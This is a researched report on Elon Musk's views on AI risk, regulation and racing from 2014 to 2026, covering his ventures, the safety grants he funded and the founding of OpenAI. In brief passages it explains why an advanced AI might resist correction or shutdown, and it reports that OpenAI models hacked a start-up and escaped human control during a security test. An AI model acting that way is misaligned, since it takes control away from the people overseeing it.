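# Elon Musk's positions on AI risk, regulation and racing, 2014–2026

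## Who Musk is in AI, and how to tell whether a position changed

Elon Musk, born in South Africa in 1971, is an American businessman who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Since 2014 he has warned publicly that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. In that time he has also invested in AI companies, helped start one of the most important ones and built another that he controls. Either his views changed, or they always allowed for building AI despite the danger.

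### His AI ventures

Musk's first stake was in DeepMind, a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis and two others started in 2010. According to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), Musk invested $5 million around 2012–13 to keep an eye on the technology. Hassabis had told him that a sufficiently advanced AI could follow people to Mars and destroy a colony there. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after Musk had failed to put together a rival bid.

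In December 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, which later made ChatGPT. He put about $38 million into it, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and left its board in February 2018. Tesla was developing automated driving software, the chips to run it and a humanoid robot called Optimus. Fortune (2023) quoted regulatory filings in which the car maker described itself as "increasingly focused" on AI and robotics. Musk also co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Fortune (2026) reported his testimony that its goal is "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis". The idea is that people joined to machines would have a better chance of keeping up with them.

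Musk's most important venture for this report is xAI, which he founded in March 2023 and which makes the Grok models. It took over the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. *Inside Elon Musk's AI Ecosystem* (Gonzales, 2026) put xAI at the centre of a group of separate businesses with overlapping needs for data and computing power. xAI has since changed its name more than once and now trades as SpaceXSI, but the old name is less confusing because nearly all the evidence from these years concerns "xAI".

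The more control Musk has over a company, the more its actions count as his own. He clearly controls xAI. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company expected him to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. Only a majority of a special class of shares can remove him from the board, and he was to own about 91.6% of that class. At OpenAI he was one of several founders and board members, and none of its actions after February 2018 are his.

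### Why people fear advanced AI, and what slowing it down would mean

The worry is mostly about systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

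The argument that such systems could end humanity starts from how developers make them. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A system that scores well in training may still pursue something its makers didn't want when it meets situations the training never covered. Developers can fix this flaw in a weak system. But a system that plans better than people do would have a reason to resist correction, even without malice, because almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and has more resources. If it were capable enough, it might resist successfully.

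Some sceptics doubt that training produces the kind of lasting aims the argument needs. Others expect capability to rise gradually enough for people to find failures in weaker systems and learn to prevent them. Developers have not claimed to have solved the problem. In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike of OpenAI wrote that they had no solution for "steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent A.I." (quoted in Hagy, 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*). Three years later OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). This is much stronger evidence that AI systems can act outside the limits their makers set than that people could not stop them.

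Another fear is about who controls the technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm too. Musk's version of this fear concerns companies. Hagy quotes him as not wanting "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". Slowing everyone down helps if the danger is a system that nobody can control, whereas having more competitors helps if the danger is a monopoly. Someone who holds both fears can switch remedies without changing any belief, which is one reason Musk's positions are hard to interpret.

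Regulation here means rules with legal force, such as a duty to test a model and publish the results, or a requirement that companies get a licence before training one. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the legislature passed but the governor vetoed, would have set safety duties for developers of the most expensive AI models. Voluntary commitments, such as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities that President Trump and AI company leaders signed on 29 September 2026, have no legal force.

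A pause is a fixed-term halt on training AI systems above a stated level of capability. The best-known proposal is the open letter Musk signed in March 2023, which, according to R&D World, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Pacing, as AI company leaders used the word in September 2026, is milder and means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. That month, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that both men supported a slowdown at the frontier proposed by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Someone can want pacing and still think a pause is foolish, so support for one is poor evidence of support for the other.

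Racing means developing more capable AI as fast as possible to reach some level before rivals do. The usual argument against it is that competition pushes companies to release less safe systems than they would choose without rivals. Suppose two companies are equally close to a powerful new system, and six months of testing would catch most of its faults. If both test, neither loses ground, but if only one does, the other releases first and takes the customers, the investors and much of the say over what happens next. Each company therefore has a reason to cut testing short, whatever it expects the other to do. Racing also leaves researchers and governments less time to work out how to control the systems.

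In September 2017 Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'* (Pastis, 2023) reproduces the post. Musk has also answered such concerns about racing by arguing that if AGI is coming anyway, staying out of the race means having no influence on how it turns out.

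### Belief about risk, policy position and conduct

"Musk's position on AI" covers three things that need to be kept separate. His belief about risk is how dangerous he says advanced AI is and how likely he says a catastrophe is, including any probability he gives. His policy position is the rules, regulators or agreements he publicly asks for or opposes. His conduct is what he and the companies he controls do: the money they spend, the models they release, the laws they fight and the safety measures they adopt.

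Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The head of an AI company might put the chance of catastrophe at one in five, ask for a licensing law and train large models. If new research on controlling AI lowers his estimate to one in ten, but he still supports the law and keeps training models, only his belief has changed. Or he might stop asking for the law because he expects a newly elected government to write it badly, while his estimate and the training stay the same. Or the company might cancel its next model and spend the money on testing, while he keeps saying and asking for the same things.

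Musk's testimony about xAI shows him running a risk he acknowledges, but it does not show that he changed his mind about the risk. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him whether it was a safety risk for an AI company to operate for profit. Musk answered that it "creates some safety risk", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, and agreed that xAI had that risk too. He had also told the court repeatedly that he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company, not to for-profit AI companies as such.

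Finding a real change requires comparing like with like, and the obvious comparisons often fail to do this. In a 2014 speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026) reports that he told the court in April 2026, "It could kill us all". The two remarks may express the same belief, but neither gives a probability or a date, so Musk could have made both even if he had come to think catastrophe half or twice as likely.

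Pastis reports that Musk asked for regulation and oversight of AI at a meeting of American state governors in 2017. Wanting regulation in general does not commit someone to supporting every bill, and opposing a particular bill is a reversal only if that bill does what the person had asked for.

Conduct needs the most careful interpretation, because asking for a rule that binds everybody is not a promise to follow it alone. A factory owner can sincerely lobby for a limit on the whole industry's pollution and keep polluting until it passes, since stopping alone would hand the business to competitors and leave the air about as dirty. Musk's decision to build AI after warning about it is therefore weaker evidence of a changed position than it seems. Conduct is stronger evidence when acting on the belief would have set his companies back little in the race, as with publishing the results of safety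 tests. It is also stronger evidence when a rule like the one he had asked for had a realistic chance of being adopted, and his companies had to decide whether to support it or fight it.

For each of the eight episodes in the table, this report covers Musk's belief about risk, his policy position and his conduct. Several episodes overlap in time.

| Dates | Episode |
|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | First warnings about AI and a $10 million gift for safety research |
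| 2015–2018 | Co-founding OpenAI and leaving its board |
| 2023 | Signing the pause letter and founding xAI |
| 2023–2026 | Building and releasing xAI's models |
| 2024–2026 | Supporting SB 1047, and xAI's response to later AI laws |
| 2024–2026 | Suing OpenAI |
| 2025–2026 | Serving in the Trump administration and working with it afterwards |
| 2026 | Calls to slow down and the Joint Commitment |

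### What the evidence can bear

The evidence is best on conduct, because spending leaves records and a company that sells shares to the public faces legal liability for material misstatements about it. SpaceX reports in its prospectus that its AI business made $12.7 billion of capital expenditures in 2025, against $3.8 billion for its rocket business, and there is little reason to doubt those figures. But the prospectus is also meant to sell shares, so its description of Grok as a "truth-seeking" model carries much less weight.

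The main evidence for Musk's beliefs is his own statements, often posts of a dozen words on X. Posts that short seldom include the conditions that a considered view would have. Some turn out to announce decisions. In October 2026, following President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence", Musk posted that he would rename SpaceX's AI unit SpaceXSI (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). The company did so within days.

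Other statements have landed him in court. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, alleged that his August 2018 posts about taking Tesla private were false and misleading. He settled without admitting or denying the allegation and accepted a $20 million penalty. In March 2026 a jury found that he had violated securities law with two statements made in May 2022, while he was buying Twitter, but sided with him on a third statement and on a claim that he had schemed to defraud investors. He was still contesting the verdict when SpaceX described both cases in June. Neither case concerned AI. They are a reason to check his posts about what his companies have done or will do against another source, but they are little evidence of whether he is sincere when he says that AI frightens him.

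Musk can explain himself at greater length in interviews, but the recording date matters. In July 2026 he advised people to "enjoy the ride" on AI. The News International noted that he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped. The remark therefore cannot be his response to that serious failure of control, though it can seem dismissive when read alongside the news.

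According to KTVU's *Live updates*, testimony in the lawsuit against OpenAI dealt with emails, text messages and the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Writing from the time is better evidence than recollections ten years later, and the people who wrote these messages were mostly not addressing the public. But each side picked the messages that helped its case, and each side runs a company that competes with the other's. And although an email can establish what Musk wrote on a given day, he may have written something different a week later.

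Sworn testimony is not necessarily reliable, even though the witness risks a perjury charge and faces questions from an opposing lawyer. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* says Musk "repeatedly appeared dishonest" when OpenAI's lawyer showed documents contradicting him. This is a journalist's opinion, and no court has ruled that he lied there. The trial was also a poor source of information about how dangerous AI is. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not let Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who appeared as an expert for Musk, give his opinion on how likely a catastrophe or human extinction is, The Mendocino Voice reported.

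Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a shared plan for a nonprofit. OpenAI said that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not have control. On 18 May 2026, AP reported, the jury found after two hours that Musk had filed too late, and the judge adopted that verdict and dismissed his claims. The verdict did not decide whose account was true, so the two sides' conflicting claims about what was agreed at OpenAI are still allegations.

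## First warnings and the $10 million for safety research, 2014–2018

Musk gave one of his earliest public warnings about AI in a CNBC interview on 17 June 2014 (catalogued by the research firm Emerj). He said he had invested in DeepMind and in Vicarious, an American AI company, to keep an eye on the field. Fortune (2017) quotes him citing the *Terminator* films and "some scary outcomes", and adds that he was not seeking a profit. He no longer held the DeepMind stake, because Google had bought the company that January. His reason for investing fits the story of Hassabis's warning about Mars, since a $5 million stake would have let him follow the laboratory's work but given him little influence over it.

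Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, was also gloomy. Vanity Fair (2017) quotes him as saying that human extinction would probably happen and that technology would likely play a part. The magazine suggests that this added to Musk's worry, but that is a guess.

In August 2014 Musk told his Twitter followers to read *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another post he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said it was increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* reproduces both posts.

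Bostrom argues in his book that intelligence and goals are independent, so a machine could plan brilliantly and still pursue a goal worthless to people. He also argues that a machine able to improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to correct its goals. He worried about racing too. Musk's warnings in these years condense most of this and add little. Musk also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, and said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison.

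Musk made the "demon" remark on 24 October 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aerospace department. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, noted that he spoke with unusual force. An audience member had asked Musk, who would co-found OpenAI just over a year later, whether he planned to enter the field himself, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. He replied that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and that its makers were like the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose advisory board he had joined, recorded that in the same answer he said he was "increasingly inclined" to want regulatory oversight, perhaps at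 both the national and the international level.

Musk continued his warnings while he was on OpenAI's board and after he left it. On 11 August 2017, as the United States and North Korea exchanged nuclear threats, he posted on Twitter that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea". His September post about competition between countries causing a third world war followed a speech in which Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. At the South by Southwest festival in Austin on 11 March 2018, Musk said AI was "far more dangerous than nukes". He had included the word "potentially" in his 2014 post, but that is a small difference between a written post and a remark on stage.

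### The gift to the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run Boston charity led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, was less than a year old when it held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Musk and Bostrom as speakers in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. Hassabis was on the organising committee. The organisers barred journalists and let nobody share a talk without the speaker's permission, so what Musk said there is not public.

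After the conference the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and the founders of DeepMind signed it. On 15 January, Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reported that Musk would give $10 million for such research. He said he agreed with the leading AI researchers who had called safety important. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) also credits the letter with prompting the gift.

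The Future of Life Institute set out the rules in its request for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). It excluded work meant to make AI more capable. Applicants first sent a summary of a few hundred words, and those who passed wrote a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a research centre. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, then a panel of scientists ranked them. The institute expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science and a fifth on policy, with the rest going to law, ethics, economics and education.

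Nearly 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total. Musk had capped his share of this first round at $6 million, paid in equal parts over three years, which made one-year and two-year projects awkward to fund. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, thought good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, sat on the review panel. He now runs Anthropic, and in 2026 Musk backed his call for a slowdown.

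On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute named 37 grant winners. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the total at $7.1 million, but the grants it lists add up to about $6.7 million, and the institute's later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The table shows some of the grants from this round and from a second one in 2018.

| Round | Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
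| 2015 | Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre for AI strategy and policy | $1,500,000 |
| 2015 | Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Getting AI systems to share human values | $342,727 |
| 2015 | Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Keeping superintelligence aligned with human interests | $250,000 |
| 2015 | Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Detecting situations a system was not built for | $200,000 |
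| 2015 | Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| 2015 | Michael Webb, Stanford | The economic transition to AI | $76,318 |
| 2018 | Allan Dafoe, Yale | Governance of AI | $276,000 |
| 2018 | The Anh Han, Teesside | Incentives to keep safety agreements in an AI race | $224,747 |

Several projects addressed the problem Musk repeatedly described. One aimed to build simplified models of an AI system that lacks the usual incentive to resist its programmers' attempts to correct its goals. Another studied how a system could do what a human overseer would have told it to do, without needing the overseer present for every decision.

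The largest grant went to Nick Bostrom, whose book Musk had recommended. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) says Bostrom's institute shared the grant with CSER, which Musk advised. However, the review panel chose the winners, and both institutes were obvious candidates in a field that hardly existed yet.

By the end of 2016 the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). These figures measure activity and are weak evidence of whether AI became safer. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) tried to judge the quality of the work. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were especially likely to help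 the field grow, and nine more were promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried that some academics were relabelling their existing work as safety research. Its review was not independent, because it had paid for part of the programme, but its stake in the programme's success gave it little reason to invent these doubts.

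The 2018 round gave $2 million to ten projects, all on AGI. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, describes both rounds as part of Musk's original pledge. The two rounds account for about $8 million of the $10 million.

The Future of Life Institute later organised the 2023 pause letter, and it no longer depends on Musk. Its *Finances* lists Vitalik Buterin, a computer programmer who gave in 2021, as its largest donor by far, and rules out donations from any AI company, including Musk's.

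The $10 million gift is good evidence that Musk took the danger seriously in 2015. He received no product or share in the results, and the rules excluded research that would have sped up AI. But the gift did not commit him to anything about AI he might build himself.

### The Asilomar principles and autonomous weapons

In January 2017 the institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California. Musk sat on a panel about superintelligence with Hassabis, Bostrom and Russell, according to Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017). The conference produced 23 principles for developing AI, and the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists Musk as a signatory.

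The fifth principle, "Race Avoidance", is that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". A company could pursue AGI as fast as it liked and still comply, provided it worked with its rivals to keep safety standards up. Starting a new laboratory would therefore not break the principle, but skipping safety tests to catch up with the others would. Nobody was responsible for enforcing the principles. California's legislature endorsed them unanimously in August 2018, in a resolution that placed no duties on developers.

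Another of the principles opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In August 2017 Musk and 115 other founders of robotics and AI companies signed an open letter to the United Nations body that deals with such weapons. The letter called these weapons a potential third revolution in warfare and urged governments to find a way to prevent an arms race.

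A year later he signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The letter had asked governments to act, but the pledge applied to the signatories themselves, whatever their competitors did. Musk made no comparable promise about AGI in these years.

### What he asked governments to do

Musk made his fullest case for regulation to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island on 15 July 2017. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk spoke first about AI's danger to civilisation and later said that robots would do everything better than people. *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, by e-Discovery Team, gives his answer at length.

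Musk argued that regulators usually act late. Something bad happens, the public protests, companies resist, and after many years an agency takes charge. He said societies can survive this with cars, aircraft and drugs because the harm falls on some people rather than on civilisation as a whole, but that with AI, regulating after the harm would be too late.

Musk said companies "have to be racing" to build AI because a rival that has it will crush one that doesn't, and shareholders will ask why their company isn't going faster. He argued that only a regulator could tell all the teams at once to pause, make sure the technology was safe, and continue once the regulator was satisfied. He also said he opposed over-regulation, and noted that federal agencies already regulated his car and rocket businesses.

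Musk's proposal was close to a licensing system. Work would resume when a regulator judged it safe, whereas a six-month pause ends on a set date. By 2017 he had also publicly explained why a company might race despite the danger.

Governors John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, and Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican, pressed Musk for specifics, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*. NPR (2017) reported that some politicians there doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. Musk replied that the government should first gain "insight" into the state of research. He said that once people understood it, they would be "extremely afraid", and that they should be.

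On a Tesla earnings call on 2 August 2017, Musk repeated that officials should find out what is going on before deciding which rules are appropriate. He said anything that puts the public at risk deserves at least insight from the government, which he distinguished from oversight (Fortune, 2017). At South by Southwest the following March, he again called for a public body that would begin with insight and then move to oversight, to confirm that everyone was developing AI safely.

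The sequence is a fair answer to the governors, since nobody can write good rules for a technology they don't understand. But it is much less urgent than telling every team to pause, and Musk never explained how long the first stage should last, which companies the rules should cover, or what those companies would have to disclose. A law making developers publish their safety tests would fit his first stage well. It is impossible to tell from what he said whether he would have accepted a particular law for the second.

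### His critics and his answers

A week after the governors' meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a live video that he didn't understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios about AI, and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited", but gave no argument.

Researchers had better objections. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, meaning that the danger was too remote to be worth working on yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told TechCrunch in July 2017 that people who warned of an existential threat mostly didn't work in AI, and asked what behaviour Musk wanted a regulation to change. The governors had asked the same question, and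 Musk's talk of insight answers it only in part. Even Tegmark, whose institute was spending Musk's money, said when he announced the 2015 grants that the *Terminator* scenario distracted from the real issues.

Other critics doubted Musk's motives. NPR cited a Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd in which some of them argued that he cared less about saving the world than about polishing his brand. A 2017 essay in Fortune suggested that the vehemence of his warnings was suspect, because Tesla's self-driving cars depended on machine learning. Musk had a reasonable reply to the point about Tesla, which he gave at South by Southwest. He said that narrow AI, which does one task such as driving, would eliminate jobs and produce better weapons but, unlike digital superintelligence, did not threaten the human species.

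Dowd reported in *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (2017) that Musk thought it better to try to get superintelligent AI first and share it with the world than to let a technological or government elite keep it hidden. Dowd wrote that he held this view even when the elite were friends of his, such as Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

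## Co-founding OpenAI and the dispute over who would control it, 2015–2018

Musk had been acting on this view for more than a year when Dowd reported it. In December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others. Many of the founders' emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* presents them in date order.

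### The case for building a rival to Google

Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would receive start-up-style pay if the project succeeded. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

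Google was the main rival because it had bought DeepMind the year before. Musk testified in 2026 that it had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", and that he wanted a counterpoint to it, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also distrusted the people running Google and DeepMind. Fortune reported that he traced OpenAI's origin to an insult, saying Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours his own species. In February 2016 he told Brockman that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He doesn't explain in the released emails why he thought Hassabis wanted that.

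The founders believed that nobody could prevent advanced AI and that Google would probably build it first. They thought a single company in control of it could dominate everyone else, so it needed a rival good enough to keep up. A nonprofit rival, they reasoned, would have no shareholders pressing it to take risks for money, and sharing its work would keep it from becoming a monopoly itself.

A second laboratory is a reasonable answer to the fear of monopoly, but it also gives the first one a reason to hurry. In his terms of 24 June, Altman addressed the danger from the technology itself mainly by saying that safety should be "a first-class requirement". The mission was to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. Altman proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires decide what counted as using it for the good of the world, and that the researchers'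 financial rewards not depend on what they built.

Musk wrote back, "Agree on all". He had agreed to try to be the first to build the technology he feared, eight years before he founded xAI. Altman had also been planning a public letter about regulation, which he promised to support "aggressively". But he suggested holding the letter until the laboratory was under way, and offered to leave Musk's name off.

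In November Altman proposed a rule requiring OpenAI's board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk, more concerned with scale, told Brockman that announcing $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce a $1 billion commitment instead. He wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

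Musk gave far less than he had offered. Judge Gonzalez Rogers put his donations at about $38 million in a January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). They included payments of $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office space between September 2016 and September 2020. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) said that other donors gave more than $90 million. OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk (2025) described his offer as a pledge of $1 billion, but he had offered to cover whatever other donors didn't give toward that total, which turned out to be most of it.

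The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff, and Musk volunteered to phone anyone who seemed uncertain. That afternoon he told the team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side.

### How much to share

Three weeks later an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI (publishing it for anyone to use and modify) would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever set out the argument that if AI at some point improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computing power build the unsafe kind.

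Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building such a system. He took the "open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

A one-word reply is weak evidence of a considered view. But in March 2016 Brockman sent Musk draft answers for *Wired*, which said that OpenAI would give away its research for now but might later withhold something dangerous, and Musk replied, "Sounds good". Musk claimed in his lawsuit that he had given money on the terms that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The founding papers did say that OpenAI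 would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". But after these two exchanges, Musk can hardly have thought that it would publish everything regardless of the risk.

Holding back research undermined part of the original plan. Brockman had also argued in his draft for *Wired* that many AI systems of similar ability could restrain a single bad actor. That works only if the leading laboratory's abilities spread to others. If OpenAI got ahead and stopped publishing, the world would depend on whoever controlled OpenAI. In April 2016 Musk wrote in reply to Dowd that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and that he and the others had created OpenAI for this reason.

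### Why donations no longer seemed enough

Musk pressed for speed from early on. In February 2016 he thought the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and asked his co-founders to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency". Sutskever replied that the field still lacked key ideas, and that large computing clusters mattered less than the people who had such ideas.

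By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about how much computing power a laboratory needed. He told Musk that a big cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but not run a larger experiment quickly, so universities could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors, and he said a laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power to compete. Musk asked for the cheapest way to make sure that computing power was "not a constraint".

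A month later Sutskever said that OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and needed 5,000. Buying them would cost up to $12 million, and running them for the next year another $5–6 million. Spending would then have to rise exponentially, although he believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for AGI. Musk's $20 million a year could about cover the purchase and the first year's running costs, but no donor was likely to pay for hardware on that scale.

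On 13 July Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as his go-between with OpenAI. He told her Musk thought a nonprofit had definitely been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Two days later Musk told the governors in Rhode Island that companies had to race and that only a regulator could make all of them pause, which was also OpenAI's situation.

Musk then forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company in 2018 and later become a government project.

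On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game *Dota 2*. Musk told his co-founders that night that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. The same day, he posted that AI was a greater risk than North Korea. He expressed his alarm about AI and his impatience to build it within hours of each other.

### The terms Musk wanted

Altman first proposed that he, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever take equal shares in the new company. Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge's coverage of the trial that Musk rejected this in August 2017. Brockman, whom Musk was suing, testified that Musk had just given each co-founder a Tesla Model 3, which Brockman took as an attempt to win their favor. Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla as a friendly gesture in return. In Brockman's account, as reported by AIChief, when they refused Musk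 control, he thought for several minutes, said "I decline", stormed around the table and grabbed the painting. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026).

The emails are better evidence of what the two sides disagreed about. On 28 August Zilis sent Musk notes of a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. They would accept "near full control" for him at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. But they insisted on an ironclad agreement that his control would end after two or three years, so that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They also wanted stakes somewhat larger than a tenth of his. Musk replied within minutes that this was "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start a company.

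Talks resumed anyway. A message of 4 September between Zilis and Brockman described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the shares. On 13 September Musk sent Sutskever his plan for the board, under which he could appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but "this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to 12 members, or perhaps 16, which would cut his share of the votes from 57% to a third or a quarter.

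Musk gave the same explanation at the trial, where PBS reported his testimony that his majority would have shrunk as the company grew and added shareholders. He compared it to his Tesla stake, which he said had fallen from a majority to about 15%, according to Newsday (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* quotes him as saying that initial control made sense if he was "providing almost all the money". He had already made much the same point about dilution in his 2017 email.

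But the plan didn't guarantee that Musk's control would be diluted. It set no deadline for him to give it up, and a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block a new one, and Musk would have been able to appoint four. He wrote that he didn't expect to fill those seats immediately and that serious board votes were rare. A co-founder worried about who would control AGI had good reason to want a firmer guarantee.

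Musk also wanted to be chief executive. He had his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, set up Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) registered on 15 September. OpenAI published the registration in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), where it also said Musk had told his co-founders that he didn't care about owning shares for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman repeated this under oath, according to *Musk Wanted $80 Billion to Colonize Mars Testifies OpenAI President* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had spoken of perhaps passing control to his children, though Musk said he hadn't thought about it much (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

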